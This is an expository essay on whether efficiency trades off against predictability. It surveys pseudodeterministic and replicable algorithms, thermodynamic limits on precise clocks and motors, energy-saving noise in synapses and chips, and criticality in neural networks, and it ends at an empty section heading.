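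For primes, the natural standard answer is the smallest prime of the required length. A program can find it by testing the numbers in order, and number theorists expect this to be fast. If a conjecture by Harald Cramér is right, the program would have to test at most about half a million numbers to find a 1,000-bit prime. The proven results are much weaker. *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2018) reports that the best deterministic method with a proven time limit takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps for *n*-bit primes, or 2<sup>500</sup> for 1,000 bits. The paper proves that a much faster pseudodeterministic algorithm exists for infinitely many lengths, though perhaps not for all. The proof shows that at least one of two approaches works, but not which one. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Chen, Lu and colleagues,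 2023) reduced the time to polynomial, again for infinitely many lengths. Nobody has proved that finding the same prime every time must take longer than finding any prime.

A third party might also want proof that an answer is the standard one. Checking that a timetable has no clashes is easy, but that doesn't show that the program would return the same timetable again. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden studied whether a powerful but untrusted helper could convince a fast checker that an answer is the standard one in a fixed number of messages. They proved that if this were possible for even one NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly), many complexity classes that specialists believe to be different would be the same.

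### Memory

The clearest proofs that giving the same answer every time requires extra resources concern memory. In *Pseudo-deterministic Streaming*, Goldwasser, Grossman and colleagues (2019) studied programs that read a stream of data once and have too little memory to store it. Suppose a warehouse stocks up to *n* kinds of item and tells the program whenever an item arrives or leaves. At the end, the program must name any one kind that is in stock. A randomized program can do this with memory that grows as a fixed power of log *n*. If *n* is 1,000,000, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20, and its cube is only about 8,000. A pseudodeterministic program needs memory close to *n*, apart from logarithmic factors.

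A simplified version of the proof uses the program to send a message. Alice chooses half a million of the million kinds, enters the arrival of one item of each into the program, and sends Bob a copy of its memory. Bob queries the program for a kind that is in stock. He then repeats the query, each time starting again from Alice's copy and first removing every item he has found so far, until he has recovered her whole list. There are about 2<sup>999,990</sup> possible lists, so the memory must hold nearly a million bits.

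Bob can reuse the copy only because the program is repeatable. Alice's list determines every standard answer in advance. If the program gives a nonstandard answer less than once in ten million runs, the chance that any of Bob's half a million answers is wrong is below 5%. An ordinary randomized program guarantees a correct answer only if the stream doesn't depend on its random choices. Its first answer depends on those choices, and so does Bob's next message, so the guarantee no longer applies.

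Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that less memory means less predictable answers. Any program with much less than *s* bits of memory has some input on which the entropy (uncertainty) of its answers is at least log(*n*/(*s* log *n*)). With a million kinds of item and *s* = 1,000, the answer is at least as uncertain as a random pick from about 50 equally likely answers.

Repeatability can require less memory than removing random choices. Suppose each of the *n* kinds comes in *d* colours, and the program must name a kind that is in stock in at least one colour. Apart from logarithmic factors, a deterministic program needs memory proportional to *nd*, while a pseudodeterministic one needs only *n*. An ordinary randomized program needs hardly any. The pseudodeterministic program gives each colour a random weight and keeps one weighted total for each kind. The total will almost certainly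 differ from zero if any colour is in stock, so the program can name the first kind with a nonzero total.

Repeatability also helps when an opponent can see the program's answers. Chakrabarti and Stoeckl (2023), in *Finding missing items requires strong forms of randomness*, studied programs that must keep naming a number from 1 to *n* that has not yet appeared in a stream. If the stream has at most *n*/2 numbers, an ordinary randomized program needs about log² *n* bits of memory, while a pseudodeterministic program needs nearly as many bits as the stream has numbers. But an opponent who chooses each number after seeing the previous answer can often defeat the ordinary program, because its answers reveal its random choices. The pseudodeterministic program avoids this weakness because its answers reveal nothing about its random choices.

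### Reading part of the input

Repeatability can also force a program to read more of its input. Suppose a program must estimate how many of *N* bits are ones, to within *N*/10. Reading about 100 random positions is usually enough, however large *N* is. *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) explains why a repeatable estimate requires far more reading.

Let *t* be the standard answer for a string of 1,000,000 bits with 500,000 ones. Among all the strings with standard answer *t*, let *s* be one with the fewest ones. It has at least 300,000, because *t* must be within 100,000 of the true number of ones for both strings. Changing any one in *s* to a zero changes the standard answer, since no string with fewer ones has the answer *t*. The program can detect that change only by reading the changed position. If it gives the standard answer two times out of three,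 it must therefore read each of these 300,000 or more positions with probability at least one third, which means at least 100,000 positions on average.

Aaronson and colleagues then made the problem easier by hiding one acceptable estimate in a second part of the input. An ordinary randomized program still needs only a fixed number of queries to the input, however large *N* is, but a repeatable one needs at least about √*N*, which is 1,000 for a million bits, ignoring constant factors. A quantum computer can give a repeatable answer with far fewer queries, about log *N*, because it can find the hidden estimate.

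### When repeatability is cheap

Making a program repeatable slows it only a little when it can easily single out one of the acceptable answers. Suppose an engineer wants to find the cheapest set of cables whose removal would split a network of *n* computers in two. Several sets may tie for cheapest, and a randomized method may return any of them. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (Agarwala and Varma, 2025) shows how to make any such method repeatable while increasing its running time by a factor of about log *n* · log log *n*, which is about 86 for a million computers, ignoring constant factors. The repeatable version of the fastest randomized method is still much faster than the best known deterministic method.

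The task is even easier if the cut has to separate two particular computers, *s* and *t*. Among the cheapest cuts, the program chooses the one that leaves the fewest computers on *t*'s side. Two different cuts cannot tie, because the computers on *t*'s side in both would be a smaller group that also forms *t*'s side of a cheapest cut. Agarwala and Varma build this preference into the cable prices as a tiny surcharge, then run the ordinary method once.

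An even simpler way to repeat a run on the same input is to record the seed. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who share their code, data and random choices can reproduce each other's results. Some programs have too little memory to store all their random choices, but *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space* (2018) shows how to make the answer depend on only about log *n* of them, which the program can store.

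The lower bounds still hold because they apply to programs whose runs must agree even when the seeds differ. If the warehouse always used the same seed, its program would be deterministic. With so little memory, it would then be wrong about some streams every time, and anyone who knew the seed could look for those streams.

### Learning the same rule from new data

A shared seed is not enough when the data change. Two laboratories that measure the same quantity on different samples will usually get slightly different averages. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, defined a learning algorithm *A* as replicable if, for every distribution of data,

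Pr[*A*(*S*<sub>1</sub>; *r*) = *A*(*S*<sub>2</sub>; *r*)] ≥ 1 − *ρ*.

Here *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are independent samples from that distribution, *r* is a seed that both runs use, and *ρ* is the permitted rate of disagreement.

Suppose two laboratories estimate what share of a supplier's parts are faulty, to within about 5 percentage points. If both round to the nearest 10%, they will usually report the same figure, unless the true share is close to a boundary such as 45%. They can make disagreement unlikely wherever the true share lies by using the shared seed to place the boundaries at random, 10 points apart. If their unrounded estimates differ by 0.1 points, a boundary falls between them only 1% of the time. Reducing the rate of disagreement to *ρ* requires estimates about 1/*ρ* times as precise, and therefore about 1/*ρ*² times as much data, which is 10,000 times as much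 for a 1% rate. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no method can reduce this factor by more than a constant.

The cost also grows with the number of rules a learner can choose from. If one of *M* rules is exactly right, an ordinary learner needs about (log *M*)/*ε* examples to find a rule with an error rate of at most *ε*. In February 2026 Larsen and colleagues proved that a replicable learner sometimes needs about (log *M*)<sup>3/2</sup>/*ε*, and tentatively conjectured that the cost need only grow in proportion to 1/*ρ*. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, refuted the conjecture in general by showing that the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to

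((log *M*)²/*ρ*² + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*,

where *δ* is the permitted chance of missing the target error rate. This holds when *ε* is at most 1/16, *ρ* and *δ* are at most 1/10,000, and the learner doesn't know the distribution of inputs. If it does know the distribution, (log *M*)<sup>3/2</sup>/*ρ* can replace the first term. When no rule is exactly right, the worst-case cost is about (log *M*)²/(*ρ*²*ε*²), as *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) established up to logarithmic factors.

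These formulas show how the number of examples needed grows, but they don't give precise counts. With about a million rules, a 5% error rate, and *ρ* and *δ* both at 1/10,000, an ordinary learner needs about 460 examples. Zhang's results imply that a replicable learner needs more than 100,000 in the worst case, while his algorithm uses about 50 trillion.

For some tasks, no algorithm can reliably give the same answer every time, however much data it has. Suppose two clinics want to learn the blood level above which patients have a disease. If the cutoff can be any real number, no algorithm can guarantee that both clinics will usually find exactly the same one. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, therefore studied weaker requirements. One is that the two clinics' cutoffs give any given patient the same diagnosis with high probability. Another is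 that the cutoffs usually disagree about only a small share of patients. Cutoffs of 7.01 and 7.03 would be acceptable under this second requirement if few patients fall between them.

These weaker requirements still need a shared seed, but they take far fewer examples. The VC dimension *d* of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. An ordinary learner needs about *d*/*α*² examples to do almost as well as the best rule, where *α* is the permitted extra error. For a fixed *ρ*, Hopkins and colleagues achieved agreement on any given case with about *d*/*α*² + 1/*α*⁴ examples, if there are only countably many possible cases. Requiring identical rules takes about *d*²/*α*² labelled examples, even if both learners share extra unlabelled data. With *d* = 1,000 and *α* = 0.1, identical rules take about 100 million examples, while agreement on any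 given case takes about 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Replicability can also require more computing time. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that if one-way functions exist, a fast algorithm can learn some kinds of rule with a form of differential privacy, but no fast algorithm can learn them replicably. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. In other cases, replicability takes no extra time. Suppose the rule is whether an odd number of the bits in some hidden set of positions are ones. Each example gives a linear equation about the hidden set, and with enough uniformly random examples the equations almost always have only one solution. Two learners with different data will then find the same rule.

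### How far the theorems reach

These results are the closest anyone has come to proving the tradeoff claim. The warehouse theorem compares programs that do the same task and requires the answer to be exactly predictable without the seed. It shows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that the difference in memory grows with the size of the task. But it applies only to programs that read the stream once, and the proof fails if they can read it twice. The learning results are also limited, because they concern how much data a program needs to learn a rule. They don't show that a faster program must be harder to predict once it has learned one.

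The theorems also concern exact repetition, which is different from keeping behaviour within set limits. A program that always orders the wrong item is repeatable. The low-memory warehouse program may name a different item on every run, but the item is nearly always in stock, so the variation doesn't matter to a customer who would accept any available item. If the warehouse must never sell an item it doesn't have, a clerk can check the shelf before confirming each order.

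## Noise and energy in neurons and in hardware

Theorems about programs assume a computer that executes its instructions exactly. In a real machine or a brain, heat keeps molecules and electrons in random motion, and preventing this motion from corrupting signals takes energy. If less noisy parts always use more energy, an agent that saves energy will have noisier parts, and its exact actions may be harder to predict.

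### The minimum heat for a steady output

A molecular motor is a protein that walks along a track inside a cell, powered by chemical fuel. It usually steps forward, but random collisions sometimes push it back, so the distance it covers in a given time varies. Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes*, proposed a limit on how regular such a process can be for a given amount of heat. If *X* is the net number of forward steps and *Σ* is the entropy the motor produces while taking them, then

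Var(*X*)/⟨*X*⟩² · *Σ* ≥ 2*k*<sub>B</sub>.

Here ⟨*X*⟩ is the average of *X*, Var(*X*) is its variance, and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At a constant temperature *T*, the entropy is the heat released divided by *T*.

For 1% precision, the standard deviation of *X* must be 1% of its average, so the relative variance is 0.0001 and the motor must produce at least 20,000*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy. At room temperature (300 kelvin), that means at least 8.3 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules of heat. For 0.1% precision, the minimum is 100 times as high.

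Suppose the motor steps forward twice as often as it steps back. After an average of 60,000 steps forward and 30,000 back, it has advanced 30,000 steps with a standard deviation of 300, which is 1%. Each net step releases about 0.69*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* of heat, so the total is 20,800*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, just above the minimum. If the fuel instead supplies 10*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* per step, the motor almost never steps back and reaches the same precision after only 10,000 steps, but it releases 100,000*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*. The motor can therefore release less heat for the same precision by moving slowly.

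Barato and Seifert proved the relation for processes close to equilibrium and for those that repeat a single cycle. Horowitz and Gingrich (2017), in *Proof of the Finite-Time Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Steady-State Currents*, extended the proof to observations of any length. The entropy required depends heavily on the timescale over which precision is needed. According to *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017), a clock has to produce 20,000*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy per minute to measure each minute to within 1%, but only that amount per hour to measure each hour to within 1%.

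The relation applies to running totals, such as distance covered or time elapsed. An agent's choice between two moves isn't a running total, so the relation doesn't directly limit how well anyone can predict that choice.

### Clocks that need less heat

The proofs assume a steady process whose next random jump depends only on its current state, with so much friction that momentum doesn't matter. *Classical Pendulum Clocks Break the Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation* (Pietzonka, 2021) gives a counterexample that uses a pendulum, which has momentum. In the model, a weight pulls a clock hand forward, but the hand can move to its next position only when the pendulum passes its lowest point. Random collisions with surrounding molecules keep the pendulum swinging, so it needs no fuel, and only the hand produces entropy.

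With almost no friction, the pendulum's ticks become perfectly regular. If the weight then supplies 5*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* per step, Pietzonka's formula gives 1% precision after about 270 ticks, which produce 1,350*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy instead of 20,000*k*<sub>B</sub>. *Thermodynamic cost of precise timekeeping in an electronic underdamped clock* (2023) describes a circuit that works on the same principle.

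Within a given design, a more precise clock still produces more entropy. Izumida (2026), in *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks*, calculated that for a large family of pendulum clocks, the product of relative variance and entropy is about *ε*²*k*<sub>B</sub>/2, where *ε* measures how strongly friction and the driving mechanism disturb the natural swing. If *ε* is 0.1, the product is 400 times smaller than the supposed minimum. But for a fixed *ε*, halving the relative variance doubles the entropy the clock produces.

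Quantum effects might greatly further reduce the entropy a clock must produce to be precise. Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics*, measure precision by the average number of ticks before a clock is wrong by one tick. Under the uncertainty relation, a clock that stays accurate for 1,000 ticks must produce at least 2,000*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy per tick. In their design, a single packet of energy circles a ring of *n* quantum systems, and each lap counts as a tick. The packet produces entropy only when it jumps from the last system back to the first. In their simulations, precision grew as *n*<sup>1.31</sup>, while the entropy per tick needed to grow only as 4 ln *n*. Doubling the size of the ring therefore makes the clock about 2.5 times as precise and adds only 2.8*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy per tick. The clock is a theoretical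 design, and small errors in the links between the systems would limit the useful size of the ring.

Reading a clock also produces entropy. *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock* (Wadhia, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock that counts single electric charges as they pass through two tiny traps in a semiconductor. Each tick produced about 60*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy, but recording it produced between 10<sup>9</sup>*k*<sub>B</sub> and 10<sup>11</sup>*k*<sub>B</sub>, depending on the sensor. These figures describe two particular methods and are not a proven minimum. Even so, they suggest that recording what a tiny device did can produce far more entropy than operating it precisely does.

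### Unreliable synapses

Neurons use much more energy than these physical limits require. In a blowfly's eye, sending one bit of information across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes more than 100,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, according to Schreiber and colleagues (2002). Each molecule supplies roughly 20*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, so one bit takes about 2 million *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimated that, under common simplifying assumptions, a neuron uses over 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum for the computation it performs. They attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication. So if neurons are noisy to save energy, the reason is how much energy their machinery uses in practice, because the laws of thermodynamics would allow far greater precision for the same energy.

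In a 2008 review, Aldo Faisal, Luc Selen and Daniel Wolpert described noise at every stage from the senses to the muscles. Photons and scent molecules reach the sense organs at random. Ion channels, the pores that generate a neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, open and close partly at random. A spike that reaches a synapse may fail to release a vesicle, a small packet of the chemical that carries the signal to the next neuron. But some variation that looks like noise has other causes. *Cell anatomy and network input explain differences* notes that neurons adjust their responses to recent conditions, and *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* adds that they may receive input the experimenter can't see. An observer who could measure these influences could predict the variation they cause.

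William Levy and Robert Baxter explained in 2002 how synaptic failures could save energy. A neuron combines thousands of inputs, but at any moment it either sends a spike or doesn't, so its output carries little information. Beyond some point, making the inputs more reliable uses more energy without adding information that the output can convey. They calculated that the best failure rate is about 4<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the number of bits the output carries in each short time step. If a neuron fires in 5% of time steps, *H* is about 0.29, and two thirds of the incoming signals should fail. Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk simulated networks of such neurons in *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems* (2013) and found that synaptic noise could as much as double the efficiency of transmission.

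Julia Harris, Renaud Jolivet and David Attwell argued in a 2012 review that synapses may transmit the most information per unit of energy rather than the most information overall. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports an experimental test of this idea on the synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Only about one in five incoming spikes there triggers an outgoing one. When the experimenters strengthened the connection, it carried up to four times as much information, but information per unit of energy was highest near the natural strength. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* examines whether the same is true of the next connection, from the thalamus to the cortex, and *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* reports that it is.

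These experiments show that synapses transmit less information to save energy, but they don't show that synapses drop spikes at random. A synapse could drop four spikes out of five according to a fixed rule, and an observer who knew the rule could predict its output.

### Networks that pay for precision

Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, modelled the energy needed to reduce synaptic noise. If a synapse has *n* vesicles ready, and each is released with probability *p* and then produces a response of size *q*, the total response has mean *npq* and variance *np*(1 − *p*)*q*². With 5 vesicles, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.89. With 20 vesicles, *q* = 0.25 and the same *p*, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is half as large.

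The synapse now has four times as many vesicles to move into place. Their total membrane is about 1.6 times as large, because smaller vesicles have more surface for their volume. Malkin and colleagues estimated that the protein filaments that hold the vesicles also need about 2.5 times as much energy when the standard deviation is halved. Raising *p* can instead make a synapse more reliable, but this requires more calcium, and pumping the calcium out again takes about 1.4 times as much energy.

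They then trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each connection had an average strength and an adjustable amount of random noise, and training penalised low noise as well as wrong answers. When they increased the penalty on low noise, the connections became noisier and the networks made more mistakes. The networks did considerably better when each connection could have its own noise level, because training kept the important connections precise and let the others be noisier.

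*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, by Simon Schug and colleagues (2021), also found that networks with unreliable synapses used most of their energy on a few important ones. A reviewer called it "far-fetched" to connect the energy use of cells with machine-learning tasks. Schug and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen simple models, and that firing rate is a common stand-in for energy use.

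In Malkin and colleagues' networks, saving energy made the output less repeatable and less accurate. This is a real tradeoff between energy and precision, although the modellers built the assumption that precision takes energy into the training. But the comparison isn't between equally competent networks. A better test would check whether a network with noisy connections can match the accuracy of a precise one while using less energy, and measure how much its answers then vary from run to run.

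### Palmer and O'Shea's hypothesis

In *Solving difficult problems creatively* (2015), the physicist Tim Palmer and the neuroscientist Michael O'Shea propose that noise contributes to human creativity as well as saving energy. They think creativity comes from alternating between low-energy, noisy processing and high-energy, reliable processing. Their argument starts with axons, the fibres that carry spikes. In an axon more than about 1 micrometre thick, the random opening of a single ion channel has almost no effect. An axon about 0.1 micrometres thick needs much less current, and therefore less energy, but a single channel opening at random may set off a false spike.

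In what Palmer and O'Shea call Mode 1, the brain spreads its energy over many thin, noisy neurons. In Mode 2, it concentrates the energy on fewer, thicker neurons that work reliably. Someone trying to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational might randomly think of using the geometry of circles in Mode 1, then work through that approach in Mode 2. When it fails, they might return to Mode 1 and think of the properties of even numbers, which lead to a proof. Palmer and O'Shea compare this process to simulated annealing, a search method that makes occasional random jumps to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

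Palmer (2020), in *Human Creativity and Consciousness*, calls the idea speculative. He connects the two modes with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. A person out for a walk may have to stop to multiply 23 by 17, which Palmer attributes to energy being diverted from walking to arithmetic. He also reports that half of the axons examined in human white matter are thinner than about 0.5 micrometres, and argues that the brain couldn't support the same abilities on its roughly 20 watts if all its axons were thick.

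Parts of this argument have independent support. In 2007, Faisal and Simon Laughlin's simulations showed how channel noise disturbs spikes in thin axons, and random jumps help many search programs. But neither of Palmer's papers reports an experiment on whether creative thought uses thinner axons than careful reasoning, or whether the noise in those axons produces new ideas.

The closest evidence is in *The neuronal basis of human creativity* (Malach, 2024), which attributes creative ideas to slow, spontaneous fluctuations in brain activity. In an experiment it describes, people in a brain scanner thought of as many names as they could that began with a given letter. Brain activity rose gradually before each answer, and the steepness of this rise in each person matched the steepness of their fluctuations at rest. The match disappeared when they only had to repeat a name. This supports a link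 between spontaneous activity and free recall, but listing names is a modest form of creativity, and the experiment did not measure energy use or axon thickness.

Even if the hypothesis is right, creativity need not depend on physical noise. Simulated annealing also works with pseudorandom numbers from a recorded seed, which makes the search repeatable. Palmer replies that generating those numbers takes energy, whereas a chip can save energy by letting noise in. Palmer and O'Shea also claim that Gödel's theorem would be meaningless to a deterministic machine, and that quantum noise helps explain why people can understand it. But a deterministic program checked a complete proof of the theorem in 1986, so at least the reasoning does not require noise. Randomness in how people find a proof also doesn't make it harder to check. For example, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational can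 be checked just as easily if the idea for it came at random.

### Precise spikes and variable brains

Neurons can be much less noisy than they are often said to be. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times diverged across trials. When it fluctuated, as natural input does, many of the spikes occurred at the same time in each trial, to within a millisecond. According to *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, deterministic models can accurately predict a neuron's spikes in experiments like this.

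The electrode bypassed the synapses and the incoming axons, so the experiment doesn't show that those are reliable. Their noise may still matter little if it is independent from one input to the next, because a neuron adds up many inputs. In the example with five vesicles, the standard deviation of one synapse's response was 89% of the mean, but for the sum of 1,000 such synapses with independent noise, it is less than 3% of the mean.

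Variable brain activity can also accompany steady behaviour. In 2011 Douglas Garrett and colleagues scanned younger and older adults doing three simple mental tasks. Those whose brain signals varied more from moment to moment tended to be younger, and they responded faster and more consistently. The scans measured blood oxygen, so they don't show noise in neurons directly, and age may explain part of the correlation. Still, the result shows that an observer can't infer erratic behaviour from variable brain activity. Some of that activity may even help keep the brain stable. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi, 2025) reports that in simulations and in cultured neurons, noise-driven activity restored criticality, the boundary at which activity neither dies out nor grows without limit.

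### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Suppose 101 units each answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote makes errors much rarer, as it does with repeated runs of a randomized algorithm. The chance that the majority is wrong is about one in 77,000, and with 201 units it falls to about 1.5 in a billion. An observer could therefore predict the majority's answer almost perfectly, even though any one unit's answer is hard to predict.

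The vote counter can also fail, so von Neumann's design sends each signal along a bundle of wires and uses more unreliable parts to correct errors in the bundle at every stage. This works if the parts fail rarely enough and mostly independently. Voting doesn't help if a power cut makes all 101 units wrong at once.

Redundancy also takes energy, and the amount depends on the kind of output. For a quantity such as distance, averaging over many units does not lower the minimum entropy production that the uncertainty relation sets for a given precision. A motor with 10% precision must produce at least 200*k*<sub>B</sub> of entropy. Averaging 100 such motors gives 1% precision, but together they must produce at least 20,000*k*<sub>B</sub>, the same minimum as for a single motor with 1% precision. For a yes-or-no answer, doubling the number of units, and so the energy, made errors thousands of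 times rarer.

Digital circuits benefit from the same effect. Suppose a circuit reads any voltage above the halfway mark as a 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is one sixth of the full voltage. Noise then pushes a signal across the halfway mark about 0.13% of the time. Doubling the voltage with the same noise reduces this to about one in a billion, while the energy per switch, which is proportional to the square of the voltage, quadruples. Near-perfect reliability therefore takes more energy, but the energy grows slowly compared with the fall in errors.

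### Chips that compute with noise

A fourfold saving is still attractive when errors do little harm. Palmer and O'Shea describe early chips that ran at such low voltages that noise sometimes changed the results. Palmer suggests using this approach for weather models, whose equations are approximate anyway. An error in the last digits of a temperature hardly matters there, but the computer must still get the exponent right, because it sets the size of the number. Palmer adds that large computers now use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic, so they could also save energy by not moving digits that carry no useful information.

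Newer designs use noise as a source of random samples. In October 2025, Extropic published a design for a chip made of ordinary transistors that would generate images by random sampling. The company estimated that the chip could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. The test used small pictures of clothing, so the estimate is weak evidence about larger models. Another company, Normal Computing, announced in August 2025 that it had sent the design of a noise-based chip called CN101 to be manufactured. It claimed the chip would use up to 1,000 times less energy on some tasks. Both figures come from the companies themselves, not from independent measurements.

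If such savings hold up, they will support the claim that efficiency trades off against exact predictability. A conventional chip can regenerate its samples from a short seed, but replaying a run on a noisy chip requires storing all the random bits, which takes memory and energy. The other kinds of predictability are less affected. Engineers can test how often the chip produces each kind of output, though they would have to repeat the test as it ages or warms up. They can also pass its output through a small conventional circuit that blocks anything outside a permitted range. If the noisy chip uses a thousandth of the energy of the processor it replaces, that circuit could use ten times as much energy as the chip and the total saving would still be about 99%.

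## Do brains and networks compute best at the edge of instability?

A network can be hard to predict even if its parts are reliable, because it may amplify small disturbances. Some neuroscientists and physicists think brains benefit from this amplification, because a network can compute the most with a given number of neurons when it is close to criticality, where activity neither dies out nor grows uncontrollably. If they are right, an agent with a limited number of neurons may have to be somewhat unstable to perform well.

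### Avalanches

Suppose a neuron fires one extra spike. The spike makes other neurons fire, which make further neurons fire, and so on. Physicists call the whole cascade an avalanche. The branching ratio *σ* is the average number of further spikes that each spike directly causes. The first spike causes *σ* more on average, those cause *σ*², and the average size of an avalanche is

1 + *σ* + *σ*² + … = 1/(1 − *σ*),

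provided that *σ* is below 1. If *σ* is 0.5, the average avalanche has 2 spikes, and if *σ* is 0.98, it has 50. At *σ* = 1 the sum has no limit, but most avalanches are still small. If the number of further spikes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, 37% of avalanches end with the first spike. The rare large ones make the average unlimited, although a real network eventually runs out of neurons. Above 1, activity can grow until almost every neuron fires, as in an epileptic seizure.

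Near *σ* = 1, a network can respond to a wide range of input strengths. A faint input that would soon die out at *σ* = 0.5 can start an avalanche long enough to be noticeable. A strong input starts many avalanches at once, and these run into neurons still recovering from firing. The network therefore amplifies strong inputs less than faint ones, so it can still distinguish inputs of different strengths.

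The network also amplifies random spikes, so its activity fluctuates strongly. Suppose random input keeps the average at 100 spikes per time step, and both the input and the number of spikes that each spike causes follow Poisson distributions. The variance is then 100/(1 − *σ*²), so the standard deviation is 10 spikes if the neurons fire independently (*σ* = 0) and about 50 at *σ* = 0.98. An observer who records every neuron can forecast the next step with a typical error of 10 spikes in both cases, because at *σ* = 0.98 the spikes she has just recorded cause most of the next ones. As she forecasts further ahead, her error at *σ* = 0.98 gradually rises to about 50.

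John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported avalanches in brain tissue in 2003. They kept seven slices of rat cortex alive in culture for about four weeks, then recorded each for at least ten hours with a grid of 60 electrodes, which picked up voltages from groups of nearby neurons. They divided the recordings into steps of about 4 milliseconds and counted each unbroken run of active steps as one avalanche. The number of avalanches involving *n* electrodes was proportional to *n*<sup>−1.5</sup>, so avalanches that reached 60 electrodes were about 465 times rarer than those that reached only one. Durations followed a power law with an exponent of about −2. Both exponents match the theory for *σ* = 1, and a direct estimate of *σ* was 1.04 for avalanches that started at a single electrode.

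When Beggs and Plenz weakened inhibition with a drug, the power law disappeared, and most avalanches were either very small or spread across almost the whole grid. *Self-Organized Criticality in the Brain* (2021) reports a similar pattern in cultures grown from separated neurons, which lack the cortex's layers. The power law therefore seems to depend on how the tissue is organised.

### Between order and chaos

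An older theory applies a similar idea to computation in general. In 1990 the computer scientist Christopher Langton studied cellular automata and varied how often their rules made a cell active. Some rules quickly led to a fixed or repeating pattern, while others led to chaos. Langton argued that computation needs something in between, because an ordered system can store information but not easily move it, and a chaotic system soon scrambles it.

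In 2004 Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger tested this idea on simulated neural networks that received a stream of random bits. Networks near the boundary between order and chaos did best on tasks such as computing whether an odd number of the last few bits were ones. Ordered networks lost information about earlier bits too quickly, and in chaotic networks tiny differences in the starting state overwhelmed the effect of the input.

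Not every experiment supports this idea. In 1993 Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield used simulated evolution to find automata that could determine whether most of their cells had started out black. They did not reproduce the result of an earlier experiment by Norman Packard, which had suggested that evolution would favour rules near Langton's boundary.

The Lyapunov exponent *λ* measures how quickly two almost identical runs of a system separate. If they start a small distance *δ* apart, the distance after time *t* is about *δe*<sup>*λt*</sup>. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *Δ*, so the prediction horizon is

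ln(*Δ*/*δ*)/*λ*.

Suppose the tolerance is 1,000 times the initial error and *λ* is 0.5 per second. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, the horizon is about 14 seconds. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely only doubles the horizon.

At the boundary between order and chaos, *λ* is about zero. The formula for the horizon no longer applies, because errors grow more slowly than exponentially, if they grow at all. For example, if the error grows by its initial size every second, it reaches the same tolerance after 999 seconds. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast to more than 11 days. A critical system, meaning one at this boundary, is therefore harder to predict than an ordered one, in which errors shrink, but much easier to predict than a chaotic one.

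The boundary at *λ* = 0 also differs from the one at *σ* = 1. The branching ratio *σ* describes total activity, while the Lyapunov exponent *λ* describes how far apart two runs drift. A network can keep its total activity steady while a tiny disturbance completely changes which neurons fire.

### One extra spike

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) used recordings from living rats, in the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch, to estimate that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to directly. If each of those had the same net effect, *σ* would be 28, and activity would explode within a few steps. This does not happen, so inhibition presumably cancels most of the extra firing. Total firing then stays roughly constant, but the timing of individual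 spikes changes.

From this amplification, London and colleagues calculated that the voltage inside a neuron must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. This is substantial, since a typical neuron fires when its voltage rises about 20 millivolts above rest. They concluded that the cortex probably conveys information mainly through firing rates rather than the exact timing of spikes. If so, an observer who cannot predict individual spikes may still be able to predict the average rates that the brain uses.

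### How close the cortex is to criticality

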